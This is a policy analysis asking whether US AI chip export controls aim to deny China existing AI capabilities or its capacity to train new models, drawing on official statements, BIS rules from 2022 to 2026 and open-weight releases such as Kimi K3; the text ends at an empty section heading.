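# What US AI chip export controls are meant to deny: existing capabilities or the capacity to train new models

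## What do the chip controls restrict, and what does a downloaded model transfer?

US export controls on artificial intelligence (AI) chips require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain processors, the computers that contain them, or the machines that make them to China and a number of other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these controls within a larger code, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS issued the first set on 7 October 2022. According to BIS's announcement, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the new rules restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips, develop and maintain supercomputers, and manufacture advanced semiconductors.

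*Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains that the licence requirement was in practice a ban on sales to China, because officials told sellers to expect a "presumption of denial". The rule also binds companies outside the United States, because every advanced chip factory in the world depends on American equipment and the US government claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with it. A factory in Taiwan therefore cannot simply fill the orders that an American firm has to refuse.

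BIS has revised the rules repeatedly since then. The main steps are these:

- October 2022: BIS requires licences to send advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- October 2023: BIS extends the chip rules to more chips and 43 more countries, by the count of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme whose main compliance date GAO, the audit office of Congress, gives as 15 May.
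- April 2025: Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, discloses that it now needs a licence to sell China its H20, a chip built to comply with the earlier rules.
- May 2025: Commerce announces that it will rescind and replace the AI Diffusion Rule, in a press release that the law firm Pillsbury dates to 13 May.
- July 2025: Nvidia says that the government has assured it of licences for the H20.
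- January 2026: BIS, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), moves Nvidia's more powerful H200 from presumed denial to case-by-case review.
- November 2026: BIS requires licences for chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, and formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule.

The last entry concerns remote access. When a Chinese company rents time on chips in Malaysia, the chips stay there, and the company sends its data and instructions over the internet and gets the results back. CSET pointed out in 2023 that Chinese firms could still rent advanced chips from cloud providers this way. When BIS (2026) announced the November 2026 rule, it described the rule as bringing remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipment. The controls now cover the use of chips as well as their sale, at least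 above a certain volume.

### What a chip does in training and in running a model

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. A language model takes in text and computes how likely each possible "token" (a word or a piece of one) is to come next.

Training sets the model's weights. They start out random, so the model's first predictions are useless. The chips run a passage of text through the model, compare its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, calculate which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, and make all those changes at once. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. In later stages, developers replace the plain text with tasks and reward good answers, but the chips still mostly multiply large tables of numbers.

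AI chips do thousands of these multiplications side by side. One chip is still far too slow to train a large model and has too little memory to hold it, so developers link thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results. This is why the 2022 rule applied to chips that could both compute and communicate with other chips very quickly. CSIS read the combination as an attempt to restrict chips meant for the data centres that "train and run large AI models", without restricting the processors in game consoles.

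Running a model, called inference, uses the same kinds of chips and much of the same arithmetic as training but doesn't change the weights. Each pass through the model produces one more token of the answer. The owner of a suitable chip can use it to train models one month and serve customers the next.

Training a model and running it differ in scale. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token of training text, while running takes about two per weight for each token of output. A single answer may be a few thousand tokens long, while a training run covers trillions. According to a summary by the legal blog Inside Privacy, the International AI Safety Report 2026 put the largest training runs of 2025 at probably more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer pays for that computation once to produce the weights, and anyone who obtains a copy of them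 benefits from the computation without repeating it. Analysts sometimes call this embodied compute.

### Copying a model and copying a chip

Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows the proportions. It has 2.8 trillion weights, and Moonshot put all of them online for free on 27 July 2026. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to TechNews' *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營* (2026), which is little enough for one ordinary hard drive. Over a connection of one gigabit per second it takes about three and a half hours. A second copy costs roughly what the first did, which is to say the bandwidth and the disk. (Since Moonshot is Chinese, this particular release gave China nothing that a Chinese company did not already have. An American model of the same size would copy just as easily in the other direction.)

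A chip's design file can also be copied in minutes, but unlike a downloaded model, it computes nothing until a factory has made the chip. According to CSIS, making the chip requires specialised design software, nearly all of it American; manufacturing equipment that in many categories only American firms supply; and often the supplier's own engineers on site to keep the machines running. CSIS judged that China would have to repeat about seventy years of work by the US industry to build that equipment without American components. Nvidia's customers also depend on CUDA, the software layer through which most AI programs use its chips, and a buyer who switches to another brand has to rebuild much of that software.

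The downloaded weights cannot run without chips. Martindale (2026), in *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry*, pointed out before the files were available that a model this big would still need substantial hardware to run at scale. The main constraint is memory. Kimi K3 has 896 specialised sub-networks, or "experts", and for each token it uses only 16 of them plus some shared parts, about 104 billion weights in all. This reduces the arithmetic, but the next token may need different experts, so the operator has to keep all 2.8 trillion weights in fast memory. Moonshot recommends 64 or more AI processors. 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026) calculated that holding the files on desktop computers would take about 25 well-equipped Mac minis, and that the connections between them would be too slow.

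The recommended number is not a hard minimum. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, one user's deployment report, describes the full model running on two machines with eight Nvidia H200s each. Smaller models need much less hardware. DeepSeek R1, which another Chinese company released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights. Most people who said they ran it at home were using reduced versions, the smallest of which fit on a single desktop machine.

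Training is out of reach on equipment of this size, as a rough calculation shows. An H200 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. For one token of Kimi K3's output, at two operations for each of 104 billion weights, it needs on paper about a fifth of a millisecond. For a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a cluster of 64 H200s at full speed would need

10²⁶ ÷ (64 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 billion seconds,

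or about fifty years, and real clusters never reach full speed. An organisation can thus own enough chips to use a frontier model (one at or near the highest general capability so far) and be nowhere near able to make one.

### Three things a country can have

The Chinese columnist 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, compared the release of Kimi K3 to a three-star restaurant giving away the recipe for its signature dish, which requires 64 professional burners running at once. 快刀青衣 estimated that the hardware needed to run the model costs more than 17 million yuan (about 2.4 million dollars) and draws nearly 45 kilowatts.

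The restaurant comparison also illustrates the three terms on which the debate about the controls depends. An actor's *capability stock* is what the models it already holds enable it to do at a given date, like the recipes a restaurant has today. Its *training capacity* is the chips, and the supply of further chips, with which it can keep training new frontier models, like the test kitchen where cooks develop next year's dishes. Its *running capacity* is the chips with which it can operate trained models, which determine how many copies run and how fast, like the burners in the main kitchen. If a competitor posts a superb recipe online, the restaurant can have a better menu by the evening, but it has no more burners and no larger test kitchen.

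The restaurant comparison is misleading in one way, because a restaurant keeps its test kitchen separate from its main one, while an owner of AI chips can move many of them between training models and running them. Every chip used to serve users is one fewer for building the next model.

Analysts draw these distinctions, but officials rarely do. The 2022 announcement described what China uses for military ends as "items and capabilities". The November 2026 rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), refers to computing power sufficient for "training or running of advanced SI models" (SI, for "super intelligence", is the current administration's replacement for "AI"). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) similarly presents the rules since 2022 as an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese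 companies need to "develop and deploy" frontier models. These phrases don't show whether the controls target development or deployment.

### Why publication needs no licence

An American developer generally needs no permission under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to post a model's weights on a public website, even though people in China can download them. A provision much older than the chip controls exempts published technology and software from the EAR. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online text of the regulation, defines unclassified technology or software as "published" once it has been made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website qualifies, as does placing it in a public library, distributing it without limits at an open conference, or sending a manuscript to a journal for publication.

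The examples suggest a rule meant for scholarship and ordinary public information, and the core of the current text dates from 2016. Certain encryption software stays controlled after publication, and so do files that a computer-driven machine tool could use directly to produce a firearm or its frame or receiver. These are the only two exceptions, and neither covers model weights. The exclusion for published material applies only to technology and software, so it cannot exempt a shipment of chips from the licence requirement.

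BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule) included a control on model weights, but it covered only certain advanced closed-weight models. BIS never enforced the rule, and the November 2026 rule removed the control.

The US government has since applied export rules to closed models too. On 12 June 2026 Commerce told the American developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). According to Lawfare, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Commerce later eased the block. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets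 out the continuing dispute over whether a reply from a model on an American server is an "export"; Tech Policy Press observed that the weights in such a case never leave US territory. Anthropic could withdraw its hosted models in a day, but nobody can withdraw a published model such as Kimi K3, because the copies are on other people's disks.

### The puzzle

Suppose an American company publishes the weights of a model as strong as any in existence. This goes somewhat beyond the facts, but it isn't far-fetched. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) found Kimi K3 close to the leading models of the day on popular benchmarks. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, four to seven months behind the best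 closed ones in cyber capabilities.

Publishing the model defeats the chip controls if their aim is to deny China existing capabilities, because Chinese engineers have everything the model can do within a day, despite four years of licensing rules. But the controls may remain intact if they are meant to limit China's capacity to train new models. Chinese companies have no more chips than before and find it just as hard to buy more. When more capable models appear, they must either train a successor with the chips they have or wait for someone to publish another model.

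How much a downloaded model adds to a country's capabilities, and to its capacity to train new models, depends on the chips the country already has. A country with very few chips could run only a few copies of the model, and would gain less from it than the model's benchmark scores suggest. A country with many might use the model for research and so develop its own next model sooner, in which case the download would have added to its training capacity.

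## What did US officials say the controls were for, from 2022 to January 2025?

From the start, officials in President Joe Biden's administration gave two reasons for the chip controls. They listed dangerous things that China's armed forces and police could do with advanced computing, which suggests that the aim was to deny existing capabilities. They also argued that the United States had to stay as far ahead as possible in computing itself, which suggests that the aim was to limit China's capacity to train new models. In their main statements of the period, officials did not say which reason mattered more.

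### Sullivan and Chhabra, September 2022

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before BIS issued the first rules, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, announced a new goal for US export controls. The old goal, as Sullivan (2022) described it in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project Global Emerging Technologies Summit*, was to keep "relative" advantages over competitors in certain key technologies. Washington had worked with a "sliding scale", on which it was enough to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". What China could buy therefore improved as American technology improved. Sullivan said that the strategic environment had changed. Some technologies are foundational, "such as advanced logic and memory chips", and in these the United States had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". (Logic chips do a computer's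 calculations and memory chips hold its data.)

Kevin Wolf, a lawyer who ran export administration at Commerce under President Obama, called the speech "a transformational document" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*.

The new goal fits the capacity reading much better than the capability reading. Sullivan named no particular weapon or program that the controls had to keep from China. He said that advances in computing were producing discoveries in virtually every scientific field, creating economic growth and driving military modernisation, and he grouped computing with biotechnology and clean energy as "force multipliers". A lead in such a technology is worth having even if nobody can predict its uses. But the lead he asked for was in chips, and he did not discuss training AI models. ChatGPT was released more than two months after the speech. Reading the speech as a statement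 about training capacity therefore requires an additional inference.

Sullivan also gave an example that fits the other reading. Earlier in 2022 the United States and its allies had restricted technology exports to Russia, and Sullivan said Russia now had to put chips from dishwashers into its military equipment. He concluded that export controls could be "a new strategic asset" that harms adversaries and over time could "degrade their battlefield capabilities". This example is about what an army can do with the equipment it has, and has little to do with the size of anyone's technological lead.

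Two weeks later Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology and national security on Biden's National Security Council, explained the policy in a public conversation at the Brookings Institution. In the transcript, Brookings' *Global China* (2022), he restated Sullivan's goal as an attempt to "extend absolute advantage". He said the administration looked to restrict technologies that are hard to develop and that China would need a long time to make for itself. He saw no point in restricting something when "overnight you can replicate the technology", or when a firm in another country would take over the sale. His main example of a good target was chipmaking equipment, which he called some of "the most exquisite machinery around".

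Chhabra was not talking about model weights, but a published model fails his first test by a wide margin. An official who reasoned this way would target hardware and expect the controls to work by denying access to something that takes a long time to reproduce.

Chhabra also worried that American investment could speed up Chinese development. Existing export rules covered the transfer of a particular item or piece of intellectual property, but not what he called "technology acceleration", where American investors bring know-how to a technology already under development in a rival country and their involvement attracts further capital. The administration was considering limits on such investment to prevent this acceleration.

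But when the moderator asked about letters in which Commerce had already restricted sales of Nvidia's best AI chips, Chhabra first said the concern was what some countries might be doing with these chips in modelling, large language models and weapons development. He then described the restrictions as consistent with "maintaining technology leadership".

### The military list of October 2022

In the press release BIS issued with the first rules, Alan Estevez, the under secretary of Commerce in charge of the bureau, said his "north star" was to prevent China's "military, intelligence, and security services" from acquiring sensitive technologies with military applications. This is the narrowest of the official statements of purpose. It concerns certain users, and taken alone it would not restrict what a Chinese hospital or online retailer could buy. Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary for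 export administration, spoke more broadly in the same release. She said China wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030 and was using its supercomputing capabilities to watch its citizens and "fuel its military modernization".

In the rule itself, BIS (2022) set out the uses at length:

- faster and more accurate military decisions, planning and logistics
- autonomous military systems, including those for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming
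- calculations for designing and testing weapons, among them nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles
- AI surveillance tools that track citizens "without regard for basic human rights"

BIS then said it intended to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips "or further develop AI and 'supercomputer' capabilities for uses that are contrary to" US national security and foreign policy interests. "Further develop" refers to AI that China does not yet have, which supports the reading that the controls were meant to deny the capacity to train new models. But BIS limited this aim to certain uses, so quoting only "further develop AI" would overstate it as a declared plan to hold back Chinese AI in general.

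In practice the qualification excluded very little. BIS argued that under China's policy of "military-civil fusion", the government works to remove the barriers between civilian research and commerce and the defence industry. Exporters therefore find it hard to tell which goods will end up in a weapons programme. BIS responded by presuming denial for most licence applications, citing the risk of misuse. Controls with a military purpose thus also restricted civilian buyers, and a civilian laboratory that could not buy the chips could not train models even for civilian use.

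The list of military uses also gave the rule its legal basis. Under the EAR, BIS assigns each controlled item one or more standard reasons for control. It controlled these chips for "Regional Stability", citing China's "demonstrated intent and ability" to use them for activities of concern. BIS would have found it much harder to justify that reason with Sullivan's general wish for the largest possible lead.

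Open release of model weights is a problem for the capability reading in only some of the uses that BIS named. Programs that simulate nuclear explosions or missile flight repeatedly solve physical equations, and more computing power lets them do so in finer detail and for more designs. The chips provide that capability without a language model, so downloaded weights do not replace them. In planning and surveillance, a trained model can perform much of the task, and China could get that model from someone other than the seller of the chips.

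In one sentence of the rule, BIS objected to China's capacity to produce such advanced chips at home, regardless of what a given factory's customers might do with them. It wrote that this capacity would itself be "contrary to U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". The sentence follows a warning about the growth of China's nuclear forces, so military concerns are part of its context.

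### Models "trained on advanced computing ICs"

A year later, AI models became central to the official argument. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the October 2023 revision, said that advanced AI models "trained on advanced computing ICs" (integrated circuits, or chips) can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. It said China wanted the chips for the "development and deployment of these AI models", with the goal of surpassing the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. In 2022 BIS had treated AI as one of several things that advanced computing makes possible. In 2023 it presented model training as the step between the restricted chips and the military and surveillance uses it feared.

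"Deployment" means putting a trained model to work, so the wording also covers the capacity to run models. But BIS mostly discussed training when it explained the changes. It had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the restricted ones. It was concerned about chips that could train frontier models for uncrewed combat systems, target recognition, missile guidance and cyber attacks. It also asked the public how to avoid restricting chips that would raise no concerns "for use in training large-scale AI systems". The law firm Akin concluded in *Department of Commerce Issues New Export Controls on Semiconductors* that the revised controls aimed "in large part" at inhibiting the development of frontier models in China.

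In the same document, BIS responded to public comments on the 2022 rule. One commenter quoted Sullivan's speech as evidence of a significant shift in US policy and warned that Washington would struggle to keep the largest possible lead if it alienated its allies. BIS replied that Sullivan's remarks were an example of the administration "previewing policy" and that its own 2022 controls were "consistent with the policy" he had described. In the same paragraph, it said the controls were a response to the speed of technological advances that could serve "the most sensitive national security activities" and human rights violations. BIS therefore accepted the lead as policy and gave a military reason for wanting it.

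A second commenter cited research indicating that China's military systems rely mainly on older, less sophisticated chips made in China, on which US controls would have little effect. This is a serious problem for the view that the controls were meant to take away capabilities the Chinese military already had. BIS conceded that certain Chinese weapons may not need the most advanced chips. It replied that such chips are critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers that help design more advanced weapons, so much of its reply was about weapons that did not exist yet.

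BIS also defended acting quickly in 2022. It wrote that with six months' notice, Chinese buyers could have acquired key chipmaking tools and stockpiled parts for "future development of supercomputers". It also described the restricted goods as "key gateway items" that Chinese companies need and that nobody in China makes. Both arguments are about what China could build later.

### Kendler names both aims

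Kendler stated the two aims most clearly, at a briefing on 6 November 2023. In the edited version, WTTL's *Thea Kendler Discusses the Oct 17th Rules*, she said that experts had been working out which technologies to restrict in order to keep China from the "dangerous absolute capabilities" that future AI models might have, and to preserve "a relative AI advantage over China" in military and security matters.

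(The vocabulary is confusing. For Sullivan a "relative" advantage was the old, modest goal of staying a fixed distance ahead, and Chhabra used "absolute" for the new one. For Kendler "relative" just meant better than China, and "absolute" described things that China should not be able to do at all.)

The controls could achieve one of these purposes and fail at the other. Suppose a model can give real help with designing a biological weapon. If China obtains it, the controls have failed at the first purpose for that capability, even if the United States has a far better model. They may still be serving the second purpose, which depends on how far ahead the United States is overall. China could even fall further behind every year and still cross a dangerous threshold, though later than it otherwise would have.

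Kendler attributed the dangerous capabilities to *future* models. Nobody had trained those models in 2023, so nobody could download them, and the obvious way to keep them from China was to restrict the means of training. That afternoon's requests for public comment also sought to prevent dangerous capabilities by restricting training. Kendler said the rules limited individual chips, but a developer could reach the same capabilities by networking many weaker ones. BIS therefore wanted technical ideas for putting hard limits on the number of chips in a network. It also wanted ways to stop the restricted chips from training large general-purpose models "for capabilities of concern such as weapons modeling".

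She added that "our policy intent has not changed at all" since 2022. If so, when officials talked about frontier models in 2023, they were stating an aim that the 2022 rule already had. Chhabra's remarks about large language models a week before the first rules make this plausible, but the 2022 documents are not conclusive.

### Raimondo's doubts

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department enforces the AI export controls, said in December 2023, "We cannot let China get these chips," and asked for more money for enforcement (Martin, 2023).

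But a year later, Raimondo told the *Wall Street Journal* that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand" (Ward and Fitch, 2024, *Raimondo Says Holding Back China in Chips Race Is a 'Fool's Errand'*). She still thought it important to keep sensitive technologies from Beijing, but she considered export controls little more than "speed bumps". She said the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that put 53 billion dollars into American chip manufacturing and research, "matters more than export controls". *US Commerce Secretary* (Van Gerven, 2025) also quotes her from the interview: "The only way to beat China is to stay ahead of them."

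Raimondo's "fool's errand" remark is often quoted as a confession that the controls had failed, but it is better evidence of what she thought they could do. She called them speed bumps, meaning that they could delay China but not stop it. That is a failure if the aim was to deny China a capability for good. A delay does help if the aim was a lead, though how much depends on what the United States does with the time, and Raimondo wanted to use it for innovation at home. She still shared Sullivan's goal of staying ahead but had lost much of her confidence in one of the tools for reaching it. Her remarks also show that a senior official could describe the controls as an attempt to "hold China back" without mentioning weapons.

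### The Framework of January 2025

Three weeks after that interview appeared, Raimondo introduced the most ambitious chip rule of the period, the AI Diffusion Framework, issued on 13 January 2025. BIS said the rule was meant to regulate the worldwide spread of the most advanced AI models and of large clusters of advanced chips.

The officials quoted in BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) were also divided between denying training capacity and denying AI capabilities. Sullivan said that the rule "ensures frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries". This is the plainest official statement of the capacity aim from these years, and it applied to the whole world, since it would also keep the largest training sites out of friendly countries that were not close allies. Raimondo said that the rule would help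 keep "the most advanced AI technology" out of the hands of foreign adversaries. Matthew Borman, the acting assistant secretary, spoke of the secure spread of "AI capabilities" and of countering their use in weapons systems. Raimondo told reporters on a call that "the focus is on the frontier", according to Stoddart's *Biden admin to announce AI rule to 'enhance' national security* (2025).

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) promised to constrain countries of concern from accessing both "advanced AI systems and the computing power used to train them". The law firm Gibson Dunn read the rule the same way, describing new controls on frontier models "themselves and the computing power to create them" in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI Models and the Computing Power to Train Them* (2025).

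The dangers officials described had also changed. In 2022, BIS had mostly described a state with supercomputers and a weapons programme. In the Framework, BIS also worried that a model trained on chemical or biological data could give people without expertise protocols and help with troubleshooting, bringing a chemical or biological weapon within their reach at low cost. BIS cited a Department of Homeland Security report on the same risk from governments and other groups.

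This worry supports the capability reading more strongly than anything in the earlier rules. A small terrorist group has no training capacity to limit and no intention of building a series of frontier models, so the danger is that it obtains a single model that is capable enough. Chip controls help only indirectly, by making it less likely that a rival state trains such a model and lets others obtain it. Yet the Framework did not, in the White House's words, "in any way inhibit the publication of model weights for open-weight models".

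### How the two aims fit together

The simplest way to reconcile the statements is to treat capacity as the means and capability as the end. China's armed forces would benefit from models that can design weapons, plan operations and break into networks. Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train those models. By withholding the chips, Washington prevents or delays the models and therefore the uses on the list. On this reading, the October 2023 preamble and Kendler's sentence about future models each contain a single argument.

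It also explains why officials could talk about keeping a lead and about weapons within a minute of each other without seeing a contradiction. A government that cannot predict which military uses AI will have in five years can still try to stay ahead in whatever produces them, and cite existing uses as proof that the danger is real.

This reading's weak point is its assumption that a country has to train a model to have one. That was reasonable for an official in 2022, when the best models were closed and few in number. Once someone else publishes a strong model, an official can no longer use the reconciling argument to decide whether capability or capacity matters more, and these statements don't contain an answer. Sullivan's lead in chips would survive the publication, but Estevez's "north star" might not.

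The reconciliation also leaves out some of what Sullivan said. He wanted the largest possible lead in chips partly because computing matters for science and the economy, not just for weapons.

### Was the aim to hold back China's economy?

Critics have concluded that the military language covered a plan to keep China from catching up economically. An October 2022 news report in the NZ Herald compared the effort to American action against Soviet industries and called the new rules the most stringent US controls on technology exports to China in decades. Gregory Allen of CSIS told Fortune (2022) that they were much tougher than anything President Trump had imposed on China in his first term. Responding to Sullivan's speech in an opinion piece for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Lamb (2022) criticized Washington's national security strategy for an "ideological Cold War mentality" and called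 it a "recipe for global disorder".

Parts of the official record give the critics some support. Sullivan listed economic growth among the reasons computing matters. BIS applied a presumption of denial to license applications for exports to civilian buyers. At Brookings, the moderator mentioned "containing China" in passing while asking about Taiwan, and Chhabra answered the question without addressing the phrase. In its January 2025 fact sheet, the White House put "economic strength" in the title, warned against offshoring AI and called for "the world's AI" to run "on American rails".

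BIS denied the economic motive when commenters raised it. In the 2023 preamble, it said that it had not brought in the controls "as protective trade measures" and that it agreed with "the importance of continued trade with China". It wrote that it had chosen focused controls to avoid impairing trade for civil applications, and that it had not meant to affect China's production of older types of chip. Kendler likewise said that BIS wanted to minimise the unintended impact on trade. The White House said that under the Framework, countries of concern would still have access to chips for general-purpose applications "from telecommunications to banking".

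These denials are more convincing on protectionism than on the other charge. Protectionist measures shield domestic companies from foreign competition, while the chip controls did nearly the opposite, costing American companies sales in one of their biggest markets. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS issues the rules, states that national security requires American leadership in science and technology. BIS cited that principle as a reason to go easier on American business, first in 2023, when it explained that it did not want to undercut American companies or interfere unduly with trade, and again in the Framework, when it gave industry more time to comply.

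Critics who call the controls containment say that Washington wanted a weaker China and would accept losses at home to get it, so lost US sales are not evidence against their view. The scope of the rules is better evidence. The rules left alone the older chips used in cars and household appliances, which matter far more to Chinese industry today than the processors in AI data centres do. A government that mainly wanted to slow the Chinese economy would probably have restricted those too. But a government concerned only with the Chinese military could have kept restricting only named companies and military users, as it had before. Washington went further because it did not believe it could separate the military from everyone else.

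*United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase and Manufacture High-End Chips*, a legal account of the 2022 rules, describes them as part of "a broad legal and economic policy strategy" that serves national security goals. That description fits the record better than a hidden plan. Officials wanted a lead in a general technology mainly for security reasons, and they knew that denying a country such a technology would also slow its civilian growth. We can't tell from their public statements whether some of them also welcomed that effect.

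## How has the stated purpose changed since 2025?

President Donald Trump's second administration has kept the ban on selling China the best American AI chips. But in July 2025 its officials began to defend sales of weaker chips with the new argument that Chinese developers who build on American hardware will keep needing it. This argument gives the controls a third possible aim, which the administration has pursued only some of the time.

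### Dropping the worldwide rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Framework, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. It told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule in the meantime and promised a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS objected largely to the rule's effect on friendly countries. The Framework would have sorted countries into three tiers, and BIS said this would harm relations with dozens of them "by downgrading them to second-tier status", according to a statement quoted by the compliance-data company Kharon.

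The decision is therefore weak evidence about the administration's aims towards China. But in making it, the administration abandoned Sullivan's stated goal of keeping frontier training sites in the United States and closely allied countries.

On the same day, BIS issued guidance warning companies about letting American chips be used to train or run Chinese models, which fits the policy of 2022 to 2024. The guidance also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break US export rules and lead to fines or even prison. This second warning is odder, because keeping chips from China doesn't require anyone to stop using Chinese ones. BIS's legal ground was that Huawei had probably relied on American technology to make the chips, but the warning also discouraged buyers around the world from switching to Nvidia's main Chinese competitor.

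The replacement rule never came. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, told Congress he did not think the Framework was "worth replacing", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). He said the Framework would have stymied the global AI ecosystem.

### The H20 and the trade talks

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the October 2023 export limits. The H20 calculates slowly for an AI chip but has fast memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them. In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. It said the government was concerned that buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one, a reason BIS could also have given in 2022.

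Three months later the government promised the licences, although the chip had not changed. Officials gave mostly trade-related reasons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the H20 as a negotiating chip that the United States had used in its talks with China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected the decision to a deal on rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers buy from China. In August Trump added the condition that Nvidia and its American competitor AMD give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the Chinese sales.

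The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* raises two possible legal obstacles to such payments. The Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and the law governing BIS forbids it to collect fees for considering or issuing export licences.

### Lutnick and Sacks on dependence

Lutnick also gave a strategic reason. In a CNBC interview on 15 July 2025, he said China would not get America's best, second-best or third-best chip, and ranked the H20 fourth. He wanted to sell enough for Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that letting Nvidia sell a weaker chip in China would stop Huawei from having the whole Chinese market to itself and using the income to grow and compete abroad.

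The argument has several steps:

1. Chinese companies will buy AI chips from somebody, so a ban on Nvidia gives its customers to Huawei.
2. Those customers bring Huawei money for research, experience in manufacturing, and programmers who find and fix the faults in its software.
3. If the customers stay with Nvidia, they keep writing programs for CUDA, and every such program makes a later switch more expensive.
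4. The United States keeps its best chips for itself and its friends, so Chinese companies remain behind.
5. Washington can threaten to cut off the supply in a crisis, and the threat carries weight because the customers have no good alternative.

This policy would deny China a domestic chip industry that can do without American suppliers. That aim differs both from denying China dangerous AI capabilities and from limiting the computing power it can use to train new models.

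If China bought a million mid-range Nvidia chips and Huawei lost most of its orders, Lutnick's policy would have succeeded, even though China's training capacity would have risen sharply and its armed forces might have better models as a result. If an airtight embargo instead halved China's computing power for five years while Huawei took over the entire Chinese market, the policy would be failing from the first month by Lutnick's argument, but someone who wants to limit capacity would be pleased with it for those five years.

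In one respect, the argument returns to the "sliding scale" that Sullivan rejected in 2022, which would have allowed the sale of roughly a fourth-best chip. Lutnick presented the gap between the chips sold and the best chips as a way to keep customers.

### The H200 decision

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. This was a much larger concession, since the H200 is on paper between six and seven times as fast as the H20. The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026) called it Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. Trump still withheld Blackwell, the newer generation. If Lutnick's ranking of July was the policy, the H200 decision ended it in less than five months.

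The government's share of the proceeds also rose, to 25 per cent. *House China Panel Seeks Briefing on Nvidia H200 Chip Exports* (2025) describes the charge as a duty on chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC that pass through the United States for inspection. The route may matter legally, because a duty on goods arriving from Taiwan is, at least in form, a tax on imports.

BIS put the decision into regulations in January. Its press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), gave the purpose of Trump's announcement as "to strengthen national security". In the rule's preamble, BIS cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority" and the security benefits of leading in AI. The preamble left out Lutnick's argument and did not mention dependence, addiction or Huawei's market share.

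The conditions that BIS attached are also easier to explain as limits on capacity. An exporter has to certify that:

- American customers will not wait longer for their orders because of the sale
- making chips for China will not use factory capacity that American buyers need for equally or more advanced ones
- shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received
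- the buyer will screen its own customers, so that banned parties cannot use the chips remotely

A seller who wants customers to become dependent has little reason to limit how much they can buy. The quantity limit makes sense if BIS also cared how much computing power China gets. BIS wrote that the conditions should ensure that the buying country's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed" the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States. That is a more modest goal than Sullivan's in 2022, when he wanted the largest lead possible.

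On 19 December Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, responded with a bill that would require the government to notify Congress of chip sales to adversaries, as it does with arms sales. The bill covers any chip at least as capable as the H20, according to Bloomberg's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025), so it would apply even to the chip that Lutnick ranked fourth. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, asked Lutnick for a briefing on the evidence behind the H200 decision (Particle.news' *Congress Demands H200 Export Rationale*).

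### Objections from the other two aims

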